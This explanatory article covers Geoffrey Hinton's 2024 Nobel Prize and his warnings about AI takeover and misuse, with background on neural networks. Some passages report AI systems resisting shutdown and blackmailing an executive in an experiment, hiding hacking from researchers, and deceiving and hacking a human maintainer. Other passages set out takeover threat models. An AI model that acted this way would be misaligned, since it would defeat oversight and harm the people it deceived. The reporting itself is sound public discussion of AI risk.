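# Geoffrey Hinton's interview on CBC's The Current after his 2024 Nobel Prize

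## What was the interview, and why was Hinton on the programme?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by changing the strength of the connections. On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics jointly to Hinton and the American physicist John Hopfield. Some days later Hinton talked with Matt Galloway, the host of *The Current*, a morning current-affairs radio programme on CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. They discussed the prize and two dangers that Hinton had been warning about since 2023. One is takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back, perhaps because control is a useful subgoal (an intermediate aim that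 helps a system reach the goal it was given). The other is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm.

No recording or transcript of the conversation has been found, so its exact day, its length and Hinton's words to Galloway remain unconfirmed. The best evidence of his views that autumn comes from other occasions. In the early hours of 8 October he spoke by telephone with Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize website, and Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) includes the transcript. He took questions at a virtual press conference the same day, and the University of Toronto's *In his words* collects his main answers. He gave a longer interview in Stockholm on 6 December, which Nobel Prize Outreach published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024).

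Hinton gave CBC two other interviews that are easy to mistake for this one. In 2023 he spoke with Nil Köksal on *As It Happens*, an evening programme. Goodyear, in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*, reported that he found it "conceivable" that an advanced intelligence could take over from humans. On the day of the Nobel announcement, he talked about the call from Sweden on *Metro Morning*, CBC's local morning show in Toronto. That podcast episode, *Geoffrey Hinton thought the call from Sweden might be a scam* (2024), lasts 22 minutes and also covers the work habits of city parks staff and screening for breast cancer, so Hinton's part must have been short.

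### Hinton's career and his departure from Google

Hinton was 16 or 17 when a school friend told him about holograms, then a new invention. The friend suggested that the brain might store a memory the way a hologram stores a picture, by spreading it across the whole. Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that he has been thinking about how the brain works ever since. He studied experimental psychology and received a doctorate from the University of Edinburgh in 1978.

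Most AI researchers of that period worked with logic and hand-written rules. The National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a profile based on a visit to his Toronto home, says the rival idea that intelligence might emerge from large networks learning from experience was close to heresy at the time. At the October press conference, Hinton said the doubters had been "slightly annoying".

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Hinton worked on backpropagation, a method for finding good weights, with the psychologist David Rumelhart, whom he counts as one of his two main mentors. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It is still the usual way to train a network. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky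 and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, which broke records in image recognition. Google bought the company they had formed around the technology. Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto from 2013 to 2023, according to blogTO's *University of Toronto professor woke up confused at 1 a.m* (2024). Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

Hinton left Google in May 2023. After *The New York Times* published an interview with him about the dangers of AI, he explained his departure in a tweet. The Logic's *Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns AI becoming increasingly dangerous* reports that he said he had left so that he could discuss those dangers without considering how his words would affect Google, rather than to criticise the company. By the time of the Nobel announcement, he had been speaking publicly about the dangers for well over a year, so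 an interviewer asking about the prize had an obvious reason to ask about them too.

### Why work on neural networks won a physics prize

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) gives the citation as "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Science News' *The discovery of tools key to machine learning* observed that the choice surprised many people because such work usually counts as computer science. The academy argues that both men took their methods from physics, and the details support this.

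Hopfield's work came first. In 1982 he described a network that stores patterns and repairs damaged ones. He borrowed the mathematics of magnetic materials, in which each atom behaves as a tiny magnet and affects its neighbours. Every pattern of "on" and "off" units has a number called its energy, and training sets the weights so that the stored patterns have low energy. Given a damaged pattern, the network checks its units one at a time and switches any whose change would lower the energy. It stops when no switch would lower the energy further, and by then it has often recovered the original. Hopfield compared this to a ball rolling through a landscape until it settles in the nearest valley. Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) reports that the network in his article had 30 units and 435 connections, and that a version with 100 units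 was too much for his computer. By comparison, large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

Hinton was then at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He and his colleague Terrence Sejnowski wanted a network that could find its own categories in data, which is more than recalling stored examples. They kept Hopfield's energy and added chance. The result, which appeared in 1985, was the Boltzmann machine, a neural network that uses statistical physics to learn which patterns are likely. Its energy is

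E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ bᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. The weight between units i and j is wᵢⱼ, and the first sum counts each pair once. The bias bᵢ makes unit i more or less likely to be on, regardless of the other units' states.

In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann worked out how likely the various states of a gas are, given their energy. The same rule holds in the machine, where the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−E/T). E is the state's energy, and T is a setting called temperature, not the computer's physical temperature. Low-energy states are therefore more likely than high-energy ones, and raising T makes the probabilities more even. IIT TechAmbit's *Expanding the Boundaries of Physics* gives the rule in its physical form, which also includes Boltzmann's constant. A computer model can set that constant to 1.

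The smallest useful example has two units, a connection weight of 1, no biases and T = 1. The product of the two units is 1 only when both are on, so "both on" has energy −1 and the other three states have energy 0. Then e^(−E/T) is 2.718 for "both on" and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 5.718. "Both on" therefore has probability 2.718/5.718, about 48%, and each other state has 1/5.718, about 17%. With no connection between the units, each state would have a probability of 25%. A higher weight makes the units more likely to be on together, so a weight of 2 would raise the probability of "both on" to about 71%, and a weight of −1 would lower it to about 11%.

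A large network has too many states to list in this way, since even 30 units have more than a billion. The machine instead updates one unit at a time, turning it on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D/T)), where D is the amount by which switching the unit on would lower the energy. In the example, that probability is 73% if the other unit is on and 50% if it is off. The pattern keeps changing, but after enough updates the share of time the machine spends in each state settles at the 48% and 17% worked out above. A Boltzmann machine sometimes climbs out of an energy valley, whereas Hopfield's network could only go downhill and so got stuck in the first one it reached.

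Learning means choosing weights that make the training examples probable. Suppose both units are on in 80% of the examples and the other three patterns share the rest equally. A machine with weight 1 produces "both on" only 48% of the time. The learning rule raises the weight if the two units are on together more often in the examples than when the machine runs freely. Here the weight rises to about 2.5, where the two frequencies match.

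A practical machine also has hidden units, which receive no data directly. During training they can come to represent features that many examples share, which lets the machine recognise a new example of a familiar kind. The academy compares this to meeting a friend's sibling and seeing at once that the two must be related. Because the machine can also produce new patterns resembling its examples, the academy counts it as an early generative model, a distant forerunner of the programs that now generate text and images.

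The original Boltzmann machine was very slow. Later versions dropped the connections between units in the same layer, and in 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero, Yee Whye Teh and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used a stack of these simplified machines to give a deeper network good starting weights. Hinton described what happened next in his Nobel lecture, which The Canadian Press covered in CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). By 2009 two of his students had used the technique to recognise fragments of speech slightly better than the best existing methods, and speech recognition on Android phones later improved as Google took up the work. Researchers no longer use Boltzmann machines in this way, but Hinton says they mattered because they showed people who had thought deep networks would never work that they did. The prize-winning method is therefore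 part of the history of current chatbots, but backpropagation is more plausibly the technique they depend on.

### His reaction to the award

Hinton did not know that anyone had nominated him. He was half asleep in a hotel room in California, with his phone silent and face down, when he noticed light at its edge. A man with a Swedish accent told him that he had won the Nobel Prize in Physics. His first reaction, he recalled in December, was "I don't do physics", and he thought the call might well be a prank. He then heard more Swedish accents and decided that a whole team of impersonators was unlikely. He told Smith that night that he was in a cheap hotel with no internet connection, that it was two in the morning, and that he would probably have to cancel an MRI scan planned for that day.

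The remark about physics was fair enough. He had dropped the subject after his first year at university because he "couldn't do the complicated math", as he put it in a comment that the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world* reprints. For a couple of days he half suspected that he was dreaming, and he offered a calculation in support. The chance that a psychologist who studies the brain really wins the physics prize is perhaps one in two million, while the chance that he wins it if the whole thing is his own dream is about one in two. A dream is therefore a million times more likely. (The joke leaves out how rarely one is dreaming in the first place, which a man who works with probabilities for a living presumably knew.)

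Hinton spent most of 8 October giving interviews from the hotel, at one point alternating between *The New York Times* and the BBC. He told the BBC that AI would be comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and in the same answer that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control. Smith asked whether the prize would make a difference. Hinton thought it would, and he hoped to be "more credible" from then on in arguing that "these things really do understand what they're saying." He meant large language models, and he had in mind linguists of Noam Chomsky's school, who deny that such models understand anything. Nobel Prize Outreach, in its introduction to the call, describes the hope more broadly, as a wish that people would take his fears more seriously. The two hopes are close, since Smith had just suggested that the fear grows out of the belief that the models understand.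 The prize could give Hinton an audience, but an award for a learning method from 1985 is not evidence about what a model of 2024 understands, let alone what a later one will do.

By early December, strangers were asking Hinton for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom, according to the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to* (2024). He also received many requests for interviews.

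In the 1980s Hinton and Sejnowski were so sure that the Boltzmann machine explained the brain that they expected a Nobel Prize in medicine for it, and they agreed to split the money if only one of them won. When Hinton won in 2024, he offered Sejnowski half of his share. Sejnowski refused because the award also covered later work in which he had played little part. They decided to use the money for a prize in Sejnowski's name, for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works". The other half went to a Canadian organisation that trains people in Indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water.

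### What he said about regret

Hinton could expect a question about regret, since he had won a Nobel Prize for a technology and used the occasion to warn against it. He had already told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that he had no regrets. U of T News' *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023) gave his reason as the technology's enormous potential.

He gave a more careful answer at a press conference in Stockholm on 7 December 2024. He said he had no "guilty regret", meaning regret for doing something he knew at the time he should not do. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," CKPG Today quotes him as saying. But he added that the work might have been unfortunate, because superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, was going to arrive sooner than he had expected. He wished he had thought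 about safety earlier.

Hinton defended his research differently in the two answers. In 2023 he relied on the good that AI would do, so his defence would weaken if the harms turned out to be larger. In the later answer he relied on what he knew when he did the research, which no later disaster can change. He can therefore say that the consequences may be bad, even very bad, without accepting blame for them.

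Hinton himself gave a reason to think he could have known about the danger earlier. In the interview of 6 December, he pointed out that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, had written about machines outsmarting people in the early 1950s, before Hinton's career began. Turing had implied, in about one sentence, that this would end human control. Hinton explained that most people do not think about such a problem until it is close. He had always assumed superintelligence was a long way off, so he left the worry for later and worked on making the networks more intelligent.

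## Why did Hinton think AI might take control from people?

Turing didn't give his reasoning, and Hinton developed his own late in his career. In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, an interview from June 2024, he said he began to suspect in the spring of 2023 that digital intelligence might be "a lot better form of intelligence than us". About a week after the Nobel announcement, he said in Global News' *AI could ‘take control’ and ‘make us irrelevant’ as it advances* (2024) that once AI systems become smarter than people, "they will take control", and that nobody knows a sure way to prevent it.

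Hinton argued that digital systems can pool what they learn far faster than people can, which will probably help make them more intelligent than people. He also argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to seek control, and that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. The claim about pooling is an observation, because engineers already train networks this way. The claim that less intelligent beings rarely have control is also an observation, though the examples are few and come from nature. His claims that AI will surpass people in intelligence and then seek control are conjectures, with some evidence for each.

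### How copies pool what they learn

A digital neural network is in effect a long list of weights, so an engineer can copy it exactly and run the copies on different computers. Hinton (2023) explained in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that thousands of identical copies can each train on a different dataset and share what they learn. Each copy calculates how its own data would change its weights, and then every copy applies the average of those changes.

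Suppose three copies all have a certain weight at 0.50. One trains on medical papers, which would raise the weight by 0.04. Another trains on court judgments, which would lower it by 0.01, and the third trains on computer code, which would raise it by 0.03. The average change is +0.02, so all three copies move to 0.52. Once they have done the same for every other weight, each copy has learned something from all three collections, although it has seen only one.

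Averaging works because the copies are identical, so a given weight does the same job in each. It wouldn't work for brains because no two are wired the same way. Hinton calls computation "mortal" when it relies on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, since the knowledge dies when the hardware does. A younger machine, or a student, can acquire such knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, a process he calls "slow and painful".

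In an interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed in part in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they share. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that written English carries about one bit per letter, so a trillion bits is about ten billion sentences of 100 letters each. Someone speaking one sentence every five seconds, without sleep, would need nearly 1,600 years to say them all. This comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because many of the bits in a set of weight changes are noise or repeat one another, but the machines would remain far ahead even after a large correction.

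### Would they become more intelligent than people?

Fast sharing does not by itself make a system intelligent, because many copies of a poor learner could pool what they had each learned poorly. Hinton was careful about this inference in Stockholm, saying that better sharing "probably means" digital intelligence is the better form, according to Kalvapalle (2024).

He also based this view on how much a network can learn with the connections it has. In a *60 Minutes* interview of October 2023 that Digital Scholarship reproduces in part, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Yet the chatbots knew far more, he said, which suggested to him that they had a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. The comparison leaves out how much material each learns from. A large language model trains on trillions of words, more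 than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that. Brains may be better at learning a lot from little experience, and networks at storing a lot of experience in few connections. Hinton's evidence supports the claim that machines can know more than people more strongly than the claim that they will reason better.

Hinton relied more on the trend to argue that AI would overtake people in intelligence. He told BNN Bloomberg that GPT-4 correctly answered many questions that the smaller GPT-3 got wrong, so making models larger would be enough to make them more intelligent, and scientific breakthroughs would improve them further. By December 2024 he was saying that leading researchers largely agreed AI would overtake people but disagreed about when.

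Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, doubts that chatbots understand anything. She and Alexander Koller illustrate the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then starts answering in place of one of the people. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. On this view, a chatbot has learned the form of language but not its meaning.

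Hinton replies that a system cannot predict the next word really well without understanding the sentence. In December 2024 he complained to Nobel Prize Outreach that some scientists still called the models "just a statistical trick", despite what he saw as ample evidence of understanding. The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. If it requires experience of the things that words refer to, Bender may be right about a model that has seen only text. But the takeover argument requires only systems that can solve new problems and carry out plans, and a mimic should do badly at both. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system with properties similar to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which is well beyond making small talk by telegraph.

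The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx drew on Bender's view after the Nobel announcement, in an article for *The Toronto Star* that Marx republished in Disconnect. Marx's main complaint was the practical one that Hinton's perspective is "very unhelpful" in dealing with the harm that AI does to workers and to society. Hinton himself told Nobel Prize Outreach that the short-term risks, including lost jobs, were "very important and very urgent". But he had also told Global News that the long-term dangers concerned him most, because people think they may be science fiction. Marx can fairly object to that emphasis, since a laureate gets limited airtime, but the objection does not affect whether the long-term danger is real.

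### Why a machine might want control

Hinton is concerned about the subgoals AI might adopt. He does not suppose that it will hate people or crave power. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview with *The Atlantic* in which he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way to do this was to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in, and so probably did not want them killed.

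Greater intelligence therefore removes the danger that a system will take instructions too literally, but a system can still understand what people meant and act on something else. At a lecture in November 2026, Hinton called this "the central difficulty" and said that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different things, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

A simple example shows why an AI might develop a subgoal of staying in operation. Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions by itself, has a month-long task and an 80% chance of success if it runs to the end. If there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off first, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 80%, or 72%. Disabling the switch raises that to 80%. An agent that chooses actions only by how likely they are to complete the task will therefore disable the switch, although its goal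 doesn't include survival. Money, computing power and influence over people can raise the chance further, and they help with nearly any task, which is why Hinton expects control in particular to become a subgoal. He told *The Atlantic* that a very capable AI would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks people who fear this misunderstand where the urge to dominate comes from. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people want to survive and to outrank one another because evolution shaped them that way. Machines did not evolve, they argued, so a machine could be very intelligent without any drive to protect itself.

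Hinton could accept all of that about drives, because the agent in the example has none and still disables the switch. He has also argued that something like evolution could begin among the machines. He told BNN Bloomberg that developers already build a kind of self-preservation into chatbots so that they keep working when a data centre fails. If one chatbot is slightly more self-interested than another, it will grab more data centres, become smarter and win. This is the more speculative of his two replies, since companies, not chatbots, currently decide who gets the data centres.

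LeCun's answer to the switch problem is that engineers can write limits into the goal. In the example, the agent would leave the switch alone if the penalty for disabling it outweighed the extra eight percentage points. So he and Hinton disagree about whether engineers can reliably put such a limit into a system and keep it there. Hinton doubts it because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. Engineers write the program that tells the network how to learn, and the network then gets its structure from data. In December 2024 he compared the task to raising a child, where parents can reward and punish but rely mostly on setting a good example. He thought developers were setting a bad one by training chatbots on everything they could get, including "the diaries of serial killers".

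### Have models adopted subgoals that nobody requested?

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025), a directly relevant experiment published by Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants in invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the emails available to the model showed that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Over 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Nobody had instructed the models to protect themselves or threaten anyone.

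The researchers deliberately left the models few gentler options, so these percentages don't show how often an AI office assistant would resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against the objection that the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that a system can protect itself as a means to an end without being told to.

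In Hinton's more recent example, which happened outside a staged scenario, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Ma reported that Hinton told *The Atlantic* the agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they also learned to collaborate and hid what they had done from the researchers. The developers had asked for something close to the hacking but not for the concealment, which is more worrying because people can correct only what they can see.

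### Can the less intelligent stay in charge?

Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that the only good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He said the difference in intelligence between them is small, and that evolution still "had to put a lot of work into making that happen". In 2026 he compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", though the gap between people and a superintelligence could be much wider.

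This seems right as a description of nature, but it is a weak basis for a forecast. No animal designed the cleverer animal it lives with, chose what it learned or tested it for years before releasing it. Boards of directors and elected ministers are also partial counterexamples, since they routinely direct experts who are cleverer than they are. But those experts are only a little cleverer, and they depend on the same laws, salaries and police as everyone else. The analogy is best taken as a reason not to assume that control will be easy. Hinton took roughly that view in Stockholm, where he called people "crazy" if they were sure that all would be well or that takeover was inevitable.

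### His odds and dates

Hinton's figures are easy to confuse because they refer to different events. Most of his dates are for the arrival of AI more intelligent than people, which would not necessarily lead to a takeover. In June 2024 he gave a 50% chance that such AI would arrive within 20 years. On 6 December 2024 he told Nobel Prize Outreach that there was a 50% chance it would arrive in four to 19 years, or between 2028 and 2043. He said his guess a year earlier had been five to 20 years, so the estimated dates had not changed. In October 2026 he said more urgently that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating.

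On BBC radio in December 2024, Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. In April 2025 he gave the American network CBS the same range for the chance that AI would take over, a broader event, since an AI could take control and leave people alive. But in autumn 2023 he had told an audience in Toronto, "My guess is that they will take over," according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, and added that he hoped he was wrong. Neither later estimate fits well with that remark, since a best guess is normally something one thinks more likely than not.

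Hinton's estimates also imply that humanity would probably survive even if AI overtook people. If there is at least a 50% chance of that happening within 30 years, and only such an AI could wipe people out, then a 20% risk of extinction implies at most a 40% risk once that AI exists. But Hinton has never presented these numbers as the output of a model, and he told Global News that looking ten years ahead was like looking into fog, where one sees clearly for a certain distance and then not at all.

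In September 2026, Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a *New York Times* podcast that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton replied in *The Guardian* the following month that he was pointing to a serious risk and was not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all ...".

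Huang's first charge is an exaggeration. Hinton's largest bet was that neural networks would work, and he held to it for decades while most of his field disagreed. But he has also been badly wrong. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within about five years, and hospitals still employ many radiologists.

The charge about science is stronger. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, so the 10% is a judgement. The same lack of evidence would undermine a confident claim that the risk is close to zero. The bus comparison is flawed because a passenger can choose not to board. When he won the prize, Hinton told *The Globe and Mail*, in remarks the University of Toronto reprinted, that AI would do so much good in areas such as health care that its development was "never going to be stopped". If so, people cannot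 opt out of the risk, and what matters is how to make AI safer.

### The "maternal instincts" proposal

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton made a proposal based on his one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said developers should give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child, so that a superintelligence would look after people even though it could overpower them. He had hoped for something similar in 2023, when he said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that people might manage to keep AI "caring much more about people than they care about themselves", and then added, "But maybe not." He conceded more with the later proposal, saying "We are not going to be fully in control anymore" in GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton*.

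The maternal instinct would work only if caring for people were a goal in its own right. A system that acts kindly because training rewards kindness may stop when the rewards stop. The care would also have to last as the system learned and changed. Hinton argues that a mother who could switch off her instinct would not want to, because she does not want her baby to die, and that a caring AI would keep its concern for the same reason. That is plausible if the AI cares to begin with, but he admitted in Las Vegas that he did not know how to build in that care. Developers would also need to distinguish real care from a good imitation. The blackmail experiment suggests that this could be hard, because Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it stated that it was in a test.

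Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, spoke at the same conference and told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. A baby has very little agency, because its mother decides where it lives and what it eats, even if she comes when it cries. LeCun was more receptive and called the idea a simplified version of his own plan, in which engineers build AI to pursue only the objectives people give it, within fixed limits that include submission to humans and empathy. He and Hinton still disagree about whether anyone knows how to do this, but they agree that making AI safe will take deliberate work.

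### Christiano's warning in November 2026

After speaking at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton passed the microphone to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who gave a more immediate warning. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Field reported that Christiano told the audience he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" by late 2029, and "meaningful risks" even in the next six to 12 months.

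His reasoning starts from the training method he worked on, which rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. More capable models find more ways to get the score without helping. He gave the example of an evaluation of a Claude agent by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. To complete a challenge it had been given, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

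The case is good evidence for the part of Hinton's argument about subgoals, because the agent used deception to pursue a task and nobody had asked it to deceive. It is much weaker evidence for a takeover, because the agent deceived only one maintainer. To gain control that people could not take back, an agent would have to keep deceiving many people who were looking for deception. Christiano did not put a percentage on "high". The three years he gave end near the start of the period in which Hinton had given AI an even chance of overtaking people.

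## What misuse did he fear, and what did he want governments and companies to do?

In autumn 2024, Hinton warned about people misusing AI as well as about AI taking over. Two days after the Nobel announcement, Onmanorama (2024), the English-language site of the Indian newspaper *Malayala Manorama*, published an interview in which he listed what "bad actors" might do with AI. They could rig elections with fake videos, watch people closely enough to stop political dissent, build weapons that kill on their own, and adapt freely available models for cybercrime or bioterrorism.

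Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that December that with misuse, "people are still in charge". Governments therefore have some idea of what to do. They can prosecute the person who sends a fraudulent email or make a dangerous tool harder to get, whereas a takeover has no human culprit to deter. When Nobel Prize Outreach telephoned him on 8 October, Hinton contrasted takeover with climate change. He said everybody knows that people need to stop burning carbon, but the political will is missing. He had no such "simple recipe" for takeover, so he asked for research.

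His definition of misuse varied. In December he counted job losses as misuse, although an employer who replaces staff with software usually isn't trying to hurt anyone. In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* he treats job losses as a separate kind of harm. That is more accurate, since laws against criminals don't help people who lose their jobs legally.

His most specific remedy for misuse was for companies to stop publishing the weights of large models, a practice he called "crazy". A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close a customer's account. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot take back the copies, and anyone can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, until it no longer refuses. But publishing weights also has benefits, because universities and small firms can study and adapt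 models they could never afford to train, and a few large companies have less control over the technology. A ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing weights, and Chinese developers publish some of the strongest open models.

### Fake videos in elections

Making a convincing video of a candidate saying something she never said used to require an impersonator, a studio and skilled editors. AI can produce the face and voice in minutes, at a price almost any campaign can afford.

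American campaigns were already using such tools when Hinton won the prize. In April 2023, after President Joe Biden announced that he would run again, the Republican National Committee released a video with AI-generated images of imagined disasters in his second term. The committee disclosed in a small label that the images came from AI. Most people who hear "bad actors" don't picture an established political organisation like the committee.

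The ad is evidence that campaigns use AI, but not that the ad changed any votes. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see it. Hinton said in December 2024 that fake videos were already corrupting elections, but he gave no evidence of their effect on results.

Hinton had by then changed his mind about the remedy. According to CKOM, he said at the first Hinton Lectures, in Toronto in late October 2024, that he had once hoped labels could identify AI-made material but now thought it more practical to prove that real material was real. A video would carry a code leading to a website where the viewer could find the same video. The change makes sense, because a labelling rule depends on people admitting that they used AI. The Republican committee did so, but someone who wants to deceive voters will not. A code, though, proves only who published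 a video, so a campaign could attach a genuine code to an ad in which its opponent gives an invented speech.

R&D World reports another of his ideas, which he called "inoculation". People would watch fake videos that ended with a notice that they were fake. This might make viewers more alert, but it might also teach them to doubt genuine footage.

### Cyberattacks

On the day of the prize, Hinton also told reporters that AI increased the risk of cyberattacks and phishing (Coates, 2024, *Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI's growing danger after Nobel Prize win*). Phishing means sending messages that trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Before chatbots, clumsy wording often exposed these messages as fraudulent, and tailoring one to a particular person took time. A language model can write fluent, personal messages in many languages for almost nothing.

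Suppose one tailored message in 1,000 succeeds. A criminal who writes 20 a day will find one victim every 50 days on average. If he uses software to send 10,000 a day with the same success rate, he will average ten victims a day, which is 500 times as many.

Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that phishing attacks had risen by 1,200% in the previous year, "probably largely" because of language models. He gave no source for the figure, and the timing alone doesn't show that language models caused the rise. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had been more careful in January 2024, when it said it expected AI to increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving attackers' existing methods.

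This supports Hinton's warning about the amount of harm, though it was a forecast, not a count of attacks. It does not support a fear that AI would soon give criminals attacks that existing defences can't stop. But many organisations neglect those defences, and more of these organisations will be harmed as attacks increase.

Keeping weights private would prevent only some of these attacks. A fraudulent email can look like an ordinary business message, so a criminal may be able to get a company's chatbot to write one. Companies also need to watch how customers use their systems.

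### Weapons

Hinton opposed military AI long before he feared an AI takeover. Coates reports that he refused funding from the American military throughout his career and moved to Canada to continue his research. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reports that in 2025 he was particularly disappointed that Google had reversed its position on military uses of AI.

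With AI, a weapon can search for a target and choose it. A guided missile steers itself to a target that a person has chosen, and a landmine kills without anyone choosing the victim but cannot search for one. An army would no longer need an operator for each AI weapon, so it could use far more of them, and there would be no operator to refuse an unlawful order.

He also fears that AI will help people engineer viruses. Governments that built biological weapons in the twentieth century needed teams of specialists, but Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach that AI would soon make it "relatively easy" to design something like Covid, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". To make the virus, that person would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and governments can watch for all of these. Yet a small chance of success matters much more here than in phishing, because a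 single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

The two kinds of weapon also need different policies. Almost every government wants to stop a lone bioterrorist, but autonomous weapons are harder to restrict because governments are the likely buyers.

### The remark about Sam Altman

While thanking his former students at the press conference on 8 October, Hinton said he was "particularly proud" that one of them had "fired Sam Altman", the chief executive of OpenAI. *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud* (Hetzner, 2024) identifies the student as Ilya Sutskever. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, and he and three other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever soon regretted it, and Altman was back within days. When a reporter asked about the remark, Hinton said that Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with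 safety than with profits".

He had told BNN Bloomberg four months earlier that the dispute was about resources, and that Sutskever wanted to spend a lot on safety while Altman did not. Other evidence supports this account. A departed team leader complained that Altman had starved the safety team of resources, Hetzner reports. OpenAI dismantled that team in May 2024 and weeks later announced a new safety committee, with Altman among its leaders, according to Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*.

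OpenAI gives a different account of the firing. It published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers concluded that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

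WilmerHale was working for a committee of OpenAI's own board, so its findings warrant some caution. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, also said that all four had concluded they could not believe what he told them, according to Fortune (2024). Hinton's joke is therefore misleading if it suggests that Sutskever and the others fired Altman over safety. His complaint about OpenAI's priorities is a separate matter, because the lawyers were examining why the directors acted, not whether the company spent enough on safety. The fate of the safety team is better evidence about that spending.

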